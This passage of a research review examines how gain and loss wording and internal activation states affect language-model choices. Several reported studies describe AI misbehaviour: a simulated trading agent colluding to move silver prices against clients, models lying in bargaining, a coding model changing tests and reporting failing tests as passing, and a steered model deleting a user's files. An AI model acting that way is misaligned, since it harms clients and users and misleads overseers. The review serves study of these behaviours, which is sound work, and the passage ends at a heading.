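DeepSeek's increase could be due to chance. Claude models never chose A with the collective wording, and the rest of their answers were refusals or other invalid replies.

Wang and Zhang conclude that biases such as loss aversion can emerge from training on human text. Their experiment can't show this, because both prompts mention survival and death. The prompts differ mainly in whose survival they emphasise. The individual prompt also states explicitly that A is safe, whereas the reader must infer this from the collective prompt.

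Responding to the wording may also be sensible here. If everyone reads the same prompt, a voter can expect more people to choose B under the collective wording. A voter who cares about those people has good reason to choose B too, since a B majority saves everyone. Under the individual wording, hardly anyone is likely to choose B, so choosing it risks death for little benefit. The models' answers fit this reasoning, because B would win easily under the collective wording and lose badly under the individual one. A purely selfish voter should still choose A under both.

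The difference was much smaller in answers with visible reasoning. The share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% with reasoning and from 5.4% to 81.1% without it. Wang and Zhang treat this comparison as exploratory. The two sets of answers may come largely from different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

### Suggested amounts in group decisions

In some group decisions, participants choose an amount instead of voting, and an interface may fill in a suggested amount beforehand. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) tested such suggestions with seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. In one game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource that loses value if the group takes too much. In the other, each player contributes up to 30 tokens, and players lose their contributions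 if the total falls below 60.

The researchers varied how the prompt introduced the suggested number, but didn't compare gain and loss descriptions of it. In the extraction game, telling the model that the number "has been pre-filled" raised the probability of choosing it by 70 percentage points on average, while inviting the model to select whatever number it preferred raised it by 42 points. In the contribution game, the same two wordings raised it by 43 and 15 points, respectively.

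The extraction game is about gaining tokens and the contribution game is partly about avoiding a loss, but the games also differ in their payoffs and in whether players give or take. Which game made the suggestion more powerful also varied by model. With the most neutral wording, GPT-5.4 followed the suggestion mainly when taking tokens, and Llama 3.3 mainly when contributing them.

The experiment does suggest that framing tests should control for the numbers in their prompts. If a loss frame starts a model with 30 tokens and a gain frame starts it with zero, only the loss prompt contains the number 30. The model's answers may move towards that number whether or not it treats anything as a loss.

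## Long tasks carried out by agents

An agent on a long task repeatedly meets similar wording and reads its own earlier replies and results, so the effect of a frame could build up or wear off. In the clearest test so far, a trading agent was 15 percentage points more likely to help another bank move the price of silver when the bank's requests mentioned losses rather than gains. Nearly all of that help came in response to the first two of six requests. Experiments with repeated gambles, in which the agent sees the result of each round, don't show that losses change its next choice more than equal gains do.

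### A request to move the price of silver

Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, built a trading simulation from a court case about bank traders who used chatrooms to discuss moving the silver price. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model from 2025, played Deutsche Bank's silver trading agent, with instructions to serve clients, manage risk and maximise profit. Every 15 minutes of a trading day, it received the latest price, its own position and a list of its clients' stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale or purchase when silver reaches a set price. It could then trade or hold, and reply to messages.

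The other bank, UBS, sent 58 messages over a simulated period from 2007 to 2013. In six, UBS asked the agent to push the price in a particular direction, which could trigger the clients' orders at a loss to those clients. Margolin kept the trading content the same and varied the wording around it. The neutral version of the first request was "Can you help me push silver down?" The table shows what the other versions added and how often, over all six requests, the agent traded in the direction UBS wanted.

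| Version | Added to the first request | Went along | Losses from triggered orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 5% | $0.76 million |
| Gain | "If it drops, we both come out ahead." | 10% | $1.21 million |
| Loss | "If it stays up here, we're both underwater." | 25% | $1.77 million |
| Credit | A gain sentence, then "your weight makes that happen" | 18% | $1.27 million |
| Blame | A loss sentence, then "you're the one I need to change that" | 33% | $2.81 million |

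The loss, credit and blame versions all differed significantly from the neutral one, but the gain version did not. The neutral request gives the agent no reason to help, so comparing it with the loss version doesn't isolate the effect of framing. Comparing the loss version with the gain version is more informative.

Even these two sentences differ in more than framing. The gain version describes what happens if the price stays up and the loss version what happens if it falls, so only the loss version tells the agent that it will lose money by doing nothing. That warning wasn't necessarily true. In an example that Margolin prints, the agent held no silver when UBS told it that both banks would be underwater.

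The gain and loss versions of the second request, which asked the agent to push the price through a certain level, are more closely matched. The loss version was that without this "neither desk has anything to show", and the gain version was that with it "both desks have something real to show".

### Ten episodes per version

Margolin ran ten episodes, or complete simulations, of each version. The resulting 60 requests per version aren't independent tests, because the agent rereads the earlier conversation before each decision. Margolin therefore tested the differences by reshuffling whole episodes between versions. With ten episodes per version, this method could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more between two versions.

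A second analysis pooled the 240 requests from the four framed versions. It estimated how much the agent's chance of complying changed when the request mentioned a loss instead of a gain, and when it made the agent personally responsible. It compared each request only with the same request in other episodes, and accounted for decisions within an episode being related.

Loss wording raised the rate of going along by 15 percentage points (standard error 4.7), from 10% to 25% without personal responsibility and from 18% to 33% with it. Adding responsibility raised the rate by about 8 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the difference between blame and neutral wording therefore comes from the loss wording, not from blame itself.

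An agent's existing position may influence which way it trades. When Margolin controlled for this, the estimated effect of loss wording rose to 19 points, so existing positions don't explain the effect.

The gap was similar in another 50 episodes, in which a second bank supported each request in the same gain or loss frame as UBS. The agent complied 28% of the time with loss wording and 12% with gain wording. The second bank's support clearly changed the rate only in the credit version, raising it from 18% to 40%.

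### Why the effect faded

On the first two requests, which came on 7 and 12 January 2011, agents that read loss or blame wording went along 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 45% and 40% for gain or credit wording. Together with the overall totals, these figures imply that the agents went along with only 4 of the 80 later requests in the loss and blame versions and none of the 80 in the gain and credit versions.

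Margolin estimates that the effect of loss wording shrank by about 6 points with each request. But by the later requests the agents rarely complied with any version, which left little room for a difference between them. The later requests may have been harder to act on, or the agents may have become less willing to help as the conversation grew. Every episode had the same six requests in the same order, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

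The effect on what the agent said lasted longer. UBS also made proposals on days without trading, when the agent could only reply. The agent agreed to 80% of these with loss wording, 69% with blame, 28% with credit, 20% with neutral wording and 13% with gain. Margolin added this measure after the runs, but the graders saw only the neutral version of each UBS message, so they couldn't tell which frame the agent had read.

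Whether agents agreed to a trade was a poor predictor of whether they made it. At the six push requests, agents with loss wording agreed 20 times and made 15 of the requested trades, but only two of those trades came with an agreement. A monitor would have needed to check both the chat and the trading record to catch most of the agreements and most of the trades.

The refusals raise doubts about loss aversion as the explanation. On days without trading, the agent refused 44% of UBS's proposals with neutral wording, 62% with gain wording and 2% with loss wording. Loss aversion can explain why a possible loss is more persuasive than an equal gain, but not why a possible gain would be less persuasive than no reason. An offer of shared profit may sound more like an illegal scheme, and a shared loss more like a colleague in trouble. Margolin's later experiments on the model's internal states gave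 partly opposite results, so they don't settle whether loss aversion explains the refusals.

### A second model

Margolin repeated the experiment on Ministral 3 14B, a small model from Mistral, with five episodes per version. The model went along 27% of the time with neutral wording, 20% with gain framing, 23% with loss, 13% with credit and 33% with blame. None of the framed versions differed significantly from the neutral one.

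The main result did not replicate in Ministral, but this is only weak evidence against it. Ministral went along 28% of the time with the loss and blame versions combined, compared with 17% for gain and credit. That gap of about 12 points is close to Gemma's 15, although it could easily be chance. However, Ministral went along no more often with loss wording than with neutral wording, so any real effect would have to come from gain wording making it less willing to go along.

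Ministral's behaviour also varied widely between episodes that differed only in the random sampling of its replies. It went along with none of the requests in three of the five neutral episodes, but with 83% and 50% of them in the other two. Across all 25 episodes, agents that went along with the first request went along with 21% of the later ones, compared with 4% for those that didn't. An early decision can therefore affect later ones, which makes five episodes too few for a reliable average.

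### When management reports a loss

In a separate experiment, UBS used neutral wording and the agent's own management sent a memo. The loss memo reported that the desk had lost $4 million and would face closure after another loss. The gain memo reported a $4 million profit and promised expansion after another gain. The blame and credit memos also held the agent responsible. Each version had five episodes.

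| Memo | Ounces traded per day before the first chat | Went along with UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18,000 | 3% |
| Gain | 217,000 | 17% |
| Loss | 349,000 | 0% |
| Credit | 180,600 | 3% |
| Blame | 341,000 | 10% |

The memos raised trading volume 10- to 19-fold but had no clear effect on collusion. The increase isn't a framing effect, because the memos report different results and promise different consequences, and a sensible trader could respond to those differences without caring about the wording.

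The agent traded about 19 times as much with the loss memo as with the neutral memo, which is still odd, because trading very little would be the safest course if another loss would close the desk. People also sometimes take extra risks to win back a loss. But the gain memo raised trading volume 12-fold, so the agent may just have reacted to high stakes by trading more.

When management and UBS both used loss wording, the agent did what UBS asked 20% of the time, compared with 0% when only management's memo used it and 25% when only UBS did. Whether the agent helped UBS therefore depended on how UBS asked, not on the losses that management reported.

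### Incentives that change the payoff

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (June 2026), Zaman and colleagues tested how incentives affect manipulation in much stronger models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. All except Llama are reasoning models. The researchers ran 13,590 scenarios across six tasks.

In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them, so an agent can get more by exaggerating. Zaman and colleagues set the penalty for a false claim at 0, 80 or 250. At 250, where an agent can't gain by lying, the reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama hardly changed. In the committee task, an agent rated four competing candidates and had a secret tie to one of them, so it also had an incentive to influence the outcome.

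In the other four tasks, the incentive only restated or put more weight on a goal the agent already had. In one of them, an email-sorting task, the prompt described a performance metric.

The table shows how much manipulation changed, in either direction, as each factor increased. "Permission" refers to instructions that ranged from forbidding manipulation to allowing it. Zaman and colleagues call this factor framing, but it does not involve gains or losses.

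| Task | Type of incentive | Effect of incentive | Effect of permission | Effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Built in | 0.250 | 0.112 | 0.034 |
| Committee | Built in | 0.181 | 0.327 | 0.603 |
| Email sorting | Stated | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.017 |
| Shared fund | Stated | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.023 |
| Debate | Stated | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| Sales | Stated | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.087 |

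Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt has little effect unless it is part of the task's structure. The bargaining result supports this well, since the penalty mattered more than either of the other factors. The committee result is less convincing because incentives mattered least of the three factors in that task, despite their high score. Zaman and colleagues warn against comparing these scores across tasks, because each task measures manipulation differently.

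The averages also hide that stated incentives influenced some models much more than others. In the email task, the stated metric had an effect of 0.203 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.187 on Grok 4, but 0.011 on Claude Opus 4.7 and none on GPT-5.5.

Ignoring a restated goal can also be sensible, because doubling every payoff doesn't change which action is best. But a penalty for lying can make honesty the better choice. The models learned about both the goal and the penalty through text, so the important difference is whether the text changes which action has the highest payoff. This conclusion is narrower than Zaman and colleagues' advice that shaping behaviour requires changing the reward signal or the task, not just the system prompt.

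### Why wording moved the silver trader

UBS's loss wording changed Gemma's behaviour even though it changed no payoffs in the simulation, whereas stated incentives had only a weak effect. The most likely explanation is that the UBS messages gave the agent a new reason to act instead of just repeating a goal it already had. The agent was told that its desk was about to lose money and was asked for help, which gave it a reason to act whether or not the claim was true. Management also announced new consequences in its memos, and trading volume jumped.

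Wording can also change what an agent treats as acceptable. In the shared-fund task, six agents decide how much to contribute to a common pool. Instructions that forbade or allowed manipulation had three times the effect of the stated incentive in this task. UBS's loss wording may have worked similarly, by making its requests seem less improper.

The choice of model could also matter. Gemma 3 12B is far weaker than most of the models that Zaman and colleagues tested, and nobody has reported the silver experiment on models as strong as those. Zaman and colleagues also did not compare gain and loss descriptions of the same incentive. They could do so in the bargaining task by replacing the 250-point penalty for a false claim with a 250-point bonus for an honest one, which would keep the difference in points between lying and telling the truth the same.

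### Learning from rewards and penalties

An agent that receives a running score can react to each gain or loss as it happens. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this by comparing five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people on three psychological tests, with 120 people for each test.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player chooses from four decks of cards for 80 rounds. Every card gives a reward, and some also carry a penalty. Two decks give high rewards but return less in the long run because of large penalties. The other two share a higher average return, but one has frequent small penalties and the other has rare, larger ones. The player has to learn this from the results.

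All five models scored better than people. Li and colleagues also fitted a learning model with a loss aversion parameter (λ) to the choices. The last two columns show how often players chose each of the good decks in the last ten rounds.

| Player | λ | Frequent small penalties | Rare larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.10 | 32% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 27% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.17 | 9% | 88% |
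| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.19 | 40% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 1.49 | 80% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.87 | 58% | 39% |

Li and colleagues conclude that every model except GPT-4o was more loss-averse than people. That comparison is uncertain because the human estimates vary widely. Their median is only 0.59, compared with an average of about 2 in other human studies, so the low figure may come from the task or the fitting method.

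The models also differed from people in how they responded to the size of an outcome. A loss ten times as large as a gain weighs only 2.3 times as much under the average human estimates, but 6.4 times as much under GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o's λ is below 1. A model that isn't loss-averse can therefore still avoid large penalties more consistently than people do, because it responds more strongly to the size of the penalty.

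The models' deck choices don't show a common reaction to losses either. Three models preferred the deck with rare penalties, while the two with the highest λ preferred the deck with frequent ones. Both decks had the same average return, so neither preference lowered a model's expected return.

Li and colleagues came close to testing framing in a robustness check that added 100 or 200 points to the score of every round. This leaves the ranking of the decks unchanged but makes each penalty look smaller. GPT-4o still preferred the deck with rare penalties. They ran each version only ten times and only on GPT-4o, so they could have missed a small effect.

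The other two tests provide less evidence. In the card-sorting test, a wrong answer earned nothing, so there were no losses to compare with gains. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players bet part of their score on where a coin was hidden and won or lost that amount. The records of these bets could show whether a loss changed the next bet more than an equal win did, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

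### Bets after a win or a loss

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) seem to have found that models react more strongly to losses than to wins. They gave six models $100 to play a slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the bet. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. When the models could choose their own bets, the share of the balance they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win.

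These figures don't show that losses had more influence than wins, because the share of its balance that a model bets rises after a loss even if the bet stays the same. Suppose a model bets $30 of its $100 and loses. If it bets $30 again, the share rises from 30% to 43% of its balance, a relative increase of 43%. If it wins instead, its balance grows to $160, and another $30 bet is only 19% of that. To keep the share at 30%, the model would have to raise its bet to $48.

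Lee and colleagues counted any fall in the share as zero, which adds to the imbalance. The 28% rise after wins must come from larger dollar bets, while some of the 58% rise after losses could come from unchanged bets. Wins and losses also differed in size, since a $30 bet could win $60 or lose $30.

Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first bet, and in 85% when it could choose again each round. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to chasing losses. But a model that can change its bet can also raise it after a win, and Llama played many more rounds when it could change bets.

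### Equal gains and losses

Two studies used wins and losses of equal size, and neither found a stronger reaction to losses. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played slot machines that paid double the bet, so a win gained as much as a loss cost. Playing a middle-income person, the model bet about $30 after at least two wins in a row and $25 after losses. Its median bet was also $25, which suggests that only wins changed its bets. Playing a poor person, it bet about the same after wins as after losses.

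Dubedy argues that GPT-4.1 follows prospect theory without being instructed to, based on how long it played in each role: 37 rounds on average as a poor character and about one as a rich character. But the prompt told the poor character to "take calculated risks" and the rich one to "avoid unnecessary risk", so the model may have been following these instructions.

The other study points more clearly to the opposite of loss aversion, but it tested a very old model. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude 1.3 choose repeatedly between two slot machines. They estimated the model's learning rate, which is how far each result moved its expectation for the machine it had chosen. At a rate of 0, the result had no effect, and at a rate of 1, the expectation moved all the way to the new result.

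The learning rate was 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for results that were worse. If the model expected 25 cents from a machine that paid either 50 cents or nothing, winning would raise its expectation to about 47 cents, but getting nothing would lower it only to about 23 cents.

Claude 1.3 still learned more from good results than from bad ones in a second experiment, where it won or lost one point each round. A habit of staying with the same machine could produce a similar estimate, because it also makes a player slow to respond to bad results. Either way, losses didn't change the model's next choice more than equal gains did.

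### Targets that an agent sets for itself

Goals can also affect what counts as a gain or a loss during a task. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, the models could stop playing or choose among three gambles, all of which lost money on average. When the prompt told the models to set their own target balance, bankruptcies rose from about 19% of games to 36%. Nearly all of the increase came from the four commercial models.

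Prospect theory offers one explanation, because a model that uses the target as its reference point would treat any lower balance as a loss and gamble more. A simpler explanation is that a model with $100 and a target of $200 can only reach it by gambling. Some models also raised their target during the game, which gave them a reason to continue after reaching the original one.

Telling the models to maximise the reward without setting a target left the bankruptcy rate at about 19%. This instruction mostly repeated the purpose of the game, while the specific target changed the models' goal.

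## Where the effect comes from inside the model

A model could change its behaviour under a loss frame for at least three reasons. It may be repeating research findings, because its training text describes many framing experiments. It may have learned the pattern from ordinary writing, such as novels, news and emails in which people react to losses. Or the loss wording may put the model into an internal state, something like alarm, that changes what it does.

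| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Repeating research findings | Behaviour follows whichever finding the model has read, even if that finding is the opposite of the usual one |
| Habits absorbed from ordinary text | The human pattern also appears in unfamiliar situations and depends mainly on the text the model learned from |
| An internal state | Adding the state without the loss wording has the same effect as the wording, and removing it cancels the effect |

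These explanations can overlap. A model could have acquired the internal state from ordinary text, for example.

### Copying a reported experiment

In *Mimicry without understanding* (August 2026), Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin flips. Each flip could win $6, and the possible loss ranged from $2 to $7. In one version the people were loss-averse, and 60% of them rejected a flip that could win $6 or lose $5. In the other they were gain-seeking, and 65% accepted a flip that could win or lose $6. The invented experiment had either 10,583 or 43 participants. Each model then chose whether to accept or reject the same flips, in 100 runs per condition.

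| Reported experiment | λ, GPT-4o | λ, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse, 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse, 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking, 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking, 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Qwen copied the reported majority almost exactly. In the loss-averse version, half of the people accepted a possible loss of $3 and most refused one of $4, which gives a λ of 1.75 under the study's formula. In the gain-seeking version, the majority switched between $6 and $7, which gives a λ of 0.93. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction, but by less.

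The number of participants in the experiment made no detectable difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, since a 60% majority among 43 people could easily be chance. The models may also have treated the description as a hint about which answers the user wanted, in which case the number of participants wouldn't matter.

Another of their experiments suggests the copying is even more superficial. The models read about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and were told that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like, because 28 is more than 26. The models still favoured Tenits, about as strongly as when the prompt described a real preference. However, when the prompt did describe a real preference, the share of runs that followed it fell from 37.5% when doing so didn't reduce the average payoff to 17% when it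 halved the payoff.

Real papers had a similar effect. After reading the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports a mean λ of 1.96, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.79 and Qwen 1.17. After reading a later reanalysis that found a λ of only 1.07, both models had a λ of about 1.04 or 1.05. However, the models were prompted to answer using only the information provided, which is close to asking them to copy the paper.

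With no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09. Its training data almost certainly included many reports that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, yet these hardly affected its choices until a prompt included one. Copying reported findings is therefore a good explanation for framing effects in prompts that describe or resemble an experiment. Bose's result fits this explanation, since naming the framing effect greatly widened the gap. Copying is a weaker explanation for the silver trader result, because those prompts mentioned no research.

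### Patterns learned from ordinary text

Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether pretraining or fine-tuning has more influence on 32 biases, including framing and loss aversion. The study used two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own fine-tuning examples and on the other's. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning examples.

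This suggests that framing effects come largely from the original training text and that later training adjusts them, as mathematical training seems to do for lotteries. That text includes psychology papers as well as ordinary writing. Separating their effects would require training a model on text that doesn't discuss framing or loss aversion. Itzhak and colleagues also compared patterns across all the biases together, so the result may not hold for framing alone.

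Models that repeat findings about human bias or absorb human habits should make errors in the same direction as people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that the framing effect was reversed on average in all seven models tested. Loss aversion was also reversed, but the results varied too much between questions to be reliable. There were only five questions per bias, and all six models in the card experiment showed the human direction, so the reversal may depend on the questions. Still, it is evidence against the idea that any mention of a loss makes models copy the human response.

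Training on text may also give a model some of what it needs to have an internal state. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. The model read 205,200 short stories, each about one of 171 emotions, and Hollowell averaged its internal activity for each emotion. The averages formed a scale from unpleasant to pleasant that correlated with human ratings at 0.72. Some of this structure was already present in the fixed numbers that represent single words, before the model uses any context. A model can therefore learn how emotions relate to each other just by predicting text. Hollowell didn't test whether this structure affects behaviour.

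### How steering works

To find out whether an internal state drives behaviour, researchers have to change the state without changing the words. Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. Gemma 3 12B, which played the silver trader, has 48 layers and 3,840 numbers in each list.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to build a steering direction. Researchers record a model's activations, which are lists of numbers, for words about risk and for words about safety. They average the lists for each group, then subtract the safety average from the risk average to get the direction. If the first number averages 3 for the risk words and 1 for the safety words, the first number in the direction is 2. Adding the direction to the activations while the model runs should push the model towards risk, and subtracting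 it should push the model towards safety.

Any large change to the activations can disturb a model, whatever the change represents. Researchers therefore also inject a random direction of the same size and count only the effect beyond what the random direction produces.

### The silver trader's internal states

The silver trader went along with UBS's request 5% of the time, and UBS's loss wording raised that to 25%. Margolin subtracted the agent's activations after a neutral request from those after a loss request, and predicted that adding the difference to the agent's activations would also make it more willing. Compared with random directions in activation space, adding the difference instead lowered the probability of an order in UBS's direction by 6.4 percentage points, and subtracting it from the activations of agents that had read loss wording raised the probability by 9.2 points.

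That is evidence against the simplest version of the internal-state explanation, although it covers only one direction at one layer. In a later test at another layer, the state left by a blame request did raise the probability at the January requests from 36% to 50%, and the blame words themselves raised it to 48%. But Margolin chose that layer after trying 20. When the state stayed on for whole episodes, the agent went along 13% of the time, compared with 33% for the words.

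A trace of UBS's wording was also still measurable in the agent's activations in August 2011, long after the agent had mostly stopped following it.

Margolin got much larger effects from states derived from other texts, which were four-page lists of phrases evoking loss, gain, blame or credit, such as "We lost everything. All that work, wasted." Margolin recorded how each list changed the agent's activations compared with a neutral list, then injected that change at twice its natural strength, without the list in the prompt. One test injected the change throughout whole episodes, and another injected it only for a single saved decision, when UBS asked the agent to sell through a client's stop-loss order.

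| Injected state | Refused in words, whole episodes | Traded UBS's way, whole episodes | Sold at the saved decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| Random | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Loss | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Blame | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Gain | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Credit | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 10 |

In full episodes, agents with the loss or blame state refused all 60 requests, called them collusion, manipulation or a crime, and said they would report UBS. At the saved decision, the four states together led to a sale in 37 of 40 replies.

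It is unclear why the loss state made the agent refuse while UBS's loss wording made it cooperate, or why the loss state had opposite effects in the two tests.

The puzzle about wording probably arises because the state from the loss list has little in common with the state from UBS's loss requests. Their similarity was between 0.01 and 0.05, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Unlike the list, which reads like a catastrophe, UBS's message reads like a colleague asking for help. The 60 refusals are therefore weak evidence about how UBS's wording worked.

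The agent's written reasoning is a better clue. In response to the six requests to push the price, the agent used words such as "manipulation" or "collusion" in its reasoning 17% of the time with neutral wording, 38% with gain wording and never with loss wording. It never used them for the 55 requests it went along with. This fits the idea that loss wording made the requests seem less improper. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both loss and gain wording made the agent less likely to answer "yes" when Margolin asked it directly whether a request was manipulation.

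### Does conversation history explain the reversal?

Margolin attributes the opposite effects of the loss state to the conversation history, which the agent rereads before each decision. If the loss state is on from the start, the agent refuses early, then rereads those refusals and keeps refusing. At a single decision, the agent has no earlier refusals to reread, so the loss state only lowers its resistance.

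In one experiment, Margolin returned to saved decisions and combined neutral or framed histories with neutral or framed requests. Framing the history had a larger effect than framing the latest request. When both were neutral, the probability of an order in UBS's direction was 18%. Framing only the latest request raised it to 25–30%, framing only the history raised it to 41% on average, and framing both raised it to 44%.

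But a gain-framed history had almost the same effect as a loss-framed one (41.1% and 43.5%). History therefore accounted for most of the effect of framing in general, though it did not explain why the agent traded UBS's way more often under loss wording than under gain wording.

Changing the agent's own past replies had a smaller effect. When Margolin replaced earlier refusals with compliant replies, the probability rose by 3.5 points. Replacing every reply with a scripted agreement raised it by 14.6 points. Both increases are much smaller than the difference between selling in nine of ten replies and refusing every time. However, these tests used episodes without injected states and left the agent's past trades in place, so they may understate the effect of a long record of refusals.

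The saved decision also represents the whole episodes poorly. It came from a special episode in which UBS and another bank had demonstrated the scheme, and the agent had already sold towards each stop that UBS named. UBS's request also included a plan to buy the silver back at a lower price. An agent with that history may need only a small push to sell again.

In a smaller, fairer comparison, Margolin injected the loss and blame states at the January requests of ordinary neutral episodes, at the same layer and strength as in the whole-episode test. The agent went along with the requests in 55% to 57% of replies, up from 30%. It had refused them when the same states were on from the start of an episode, so something earlier in the episode probably caused the reversal.

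The agent's earlier refusals may not explain the whole-episode result, because a state that is on from the start also changes how the model processes every earlier message and market update. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by replaying a conversation full of refusals with the injection switched off. If the agent still refused, the written record would be enough to cause the refusals. The result also needs repeating, since it is based on five episodes per state.

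### Fear by prompt and by steering

Tak and colleagues compared two ways of inducing fear in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They either prompted it to pretend to be a frightened person or steered it with a direction built from texts that people had labelled by emotion. The model then accepted or rejected coin flips with possible gains and losses of $5 to $14.

The model's λ was about 1 without induced fear, but the fear prompt made it reject every flip, even one that could win $14 or lose $5. λ can't be calculated under the fear prompt because the model never switched between rejecting and accepting.

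Steering the model towards fear mainly added what Tak and colleagues call an entry fee, an extra gain the model requires before it will risk any loss. If λ stays at 1 and the fee is $3, the model needs a possible gain of $8 to risk $5 and $17 to risk $14. With a λ of 1.6 and no fee, it would also need $8 to risk $5, but $22.40 to risk $14. A fee therefore makes a model more cautious without making each extra dollar of loss weigh more. In some of the other reasoning models, steering towards fear also raised λ.

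The written reasoning differed as well. In examples from Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B, prompted models reasoned about what a frightened person would choose and then chose it. This is closer to applying knowledge about people than to being in an altered state. Under strong steering, Qwen3-8B instead wrote "I'm shaking. Wait, no, that's not right" and stopped addressing the question. Naming an emotion in a prompt and steering along the direction that represents it can thus change the same choice in different ways. Neither method tests loss wording, which usually mentions no emotion.

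### Repeated failure and cheating

Reports of failure are closer to the feedback that coding agents receive. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a direction they call task badness from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They told three models that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but not with the number of seconds.

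The models also attempted coding tasks with contradictory tests, so the only way to pass was to cheat by changing the tests. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model cheated and fell sharply afterwards. It hardly rose in runs without cheating.

Steering experiments suggest that the state contributes to the cheating. On one task, Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, but in only 39% when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted the task badness direction. Subtracting a desperation direction lowered the rate only to 64%, and subtracting a random direction left it unchanged. On another task, adding the task badness direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Doubling the amount subtracted stopped the cheating on the first task, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported failing tests as passing.

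Naturally occurring task badness probably explains much less of the cheating than the steering results suggest, because the steering doses were about ten times as large as its rise before a cheat. Most honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in all failing runs, whether or not the model cheated.

The model may not have a single internal measure of how badly things are going, either. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the current attempt is going well and affects the model's confidence. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a version of it for comparison and found it almost unrelated to task badness, though that may be because the two were built differently.

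These results don't yet show a framing effect, because ten failures are a worse outcome than one. A framing test would describe the same result as either "4 of 10 tests passed" or "6 of 10 tests failed" and compare task badness after each description. If task badness were higher after the second, reporting failures instead of passes could make cheating slightly more likely without changing any payoff.

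### Injected states and ordinary words

Some injected states produce behaviour that ordinary words don't. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a direction from sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain. They injected it into Qwen 2.5 32B, which they had fine-tuned to stop denying that it has inner states. The model then had to press one of two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other flipped a switch connected to nothing. The model chose deletion 75% of the time, compared with 13% with a random direction and 0% with no injection.

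The researchers also tried conversations in which the user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model. These conversations activated the pain direction, but the model never chose the deletion in 560 attempts without an injection. Wording that activates a state may therefore not change behaviour, even when a strong injection of that state does.

The steered model's choices are also hard to interpret as preferences. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked it which button was better and which was worse, it gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts.

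### What the states say about feelings

These experiments don't show that a model feels fear, pain or distress at a loss. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. An internal representation can influence a model's output without any feeling behind it. The model may be representing a fictional character's fear or the user's. And human writing contains the relations among emotions, so a system that predicts text could learn them without having emotions.

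The evidence that the model has its own emotions would be stronger if it came from a state that changes with the model's own history and isn't explained by what the model learned about human emotion. Task badness partly meets that standard because it rises as the agent's own attempts fail. But it combines information about the task with a blend of negative emotions learned from text, and a system could track its failures without feeling anything.

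The results don't rule out that the model has feelings either, and Margolin treats the question as unresolved. At four times their natural strength, the loss and blame states produced distressed text about the model itself. As a precaution, Margolin therefore ran the main episodes at twice natural strength and ended them by telling the agent that it had been in a simulation and had done well.

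## How to write and test scores and incentives in a prompt

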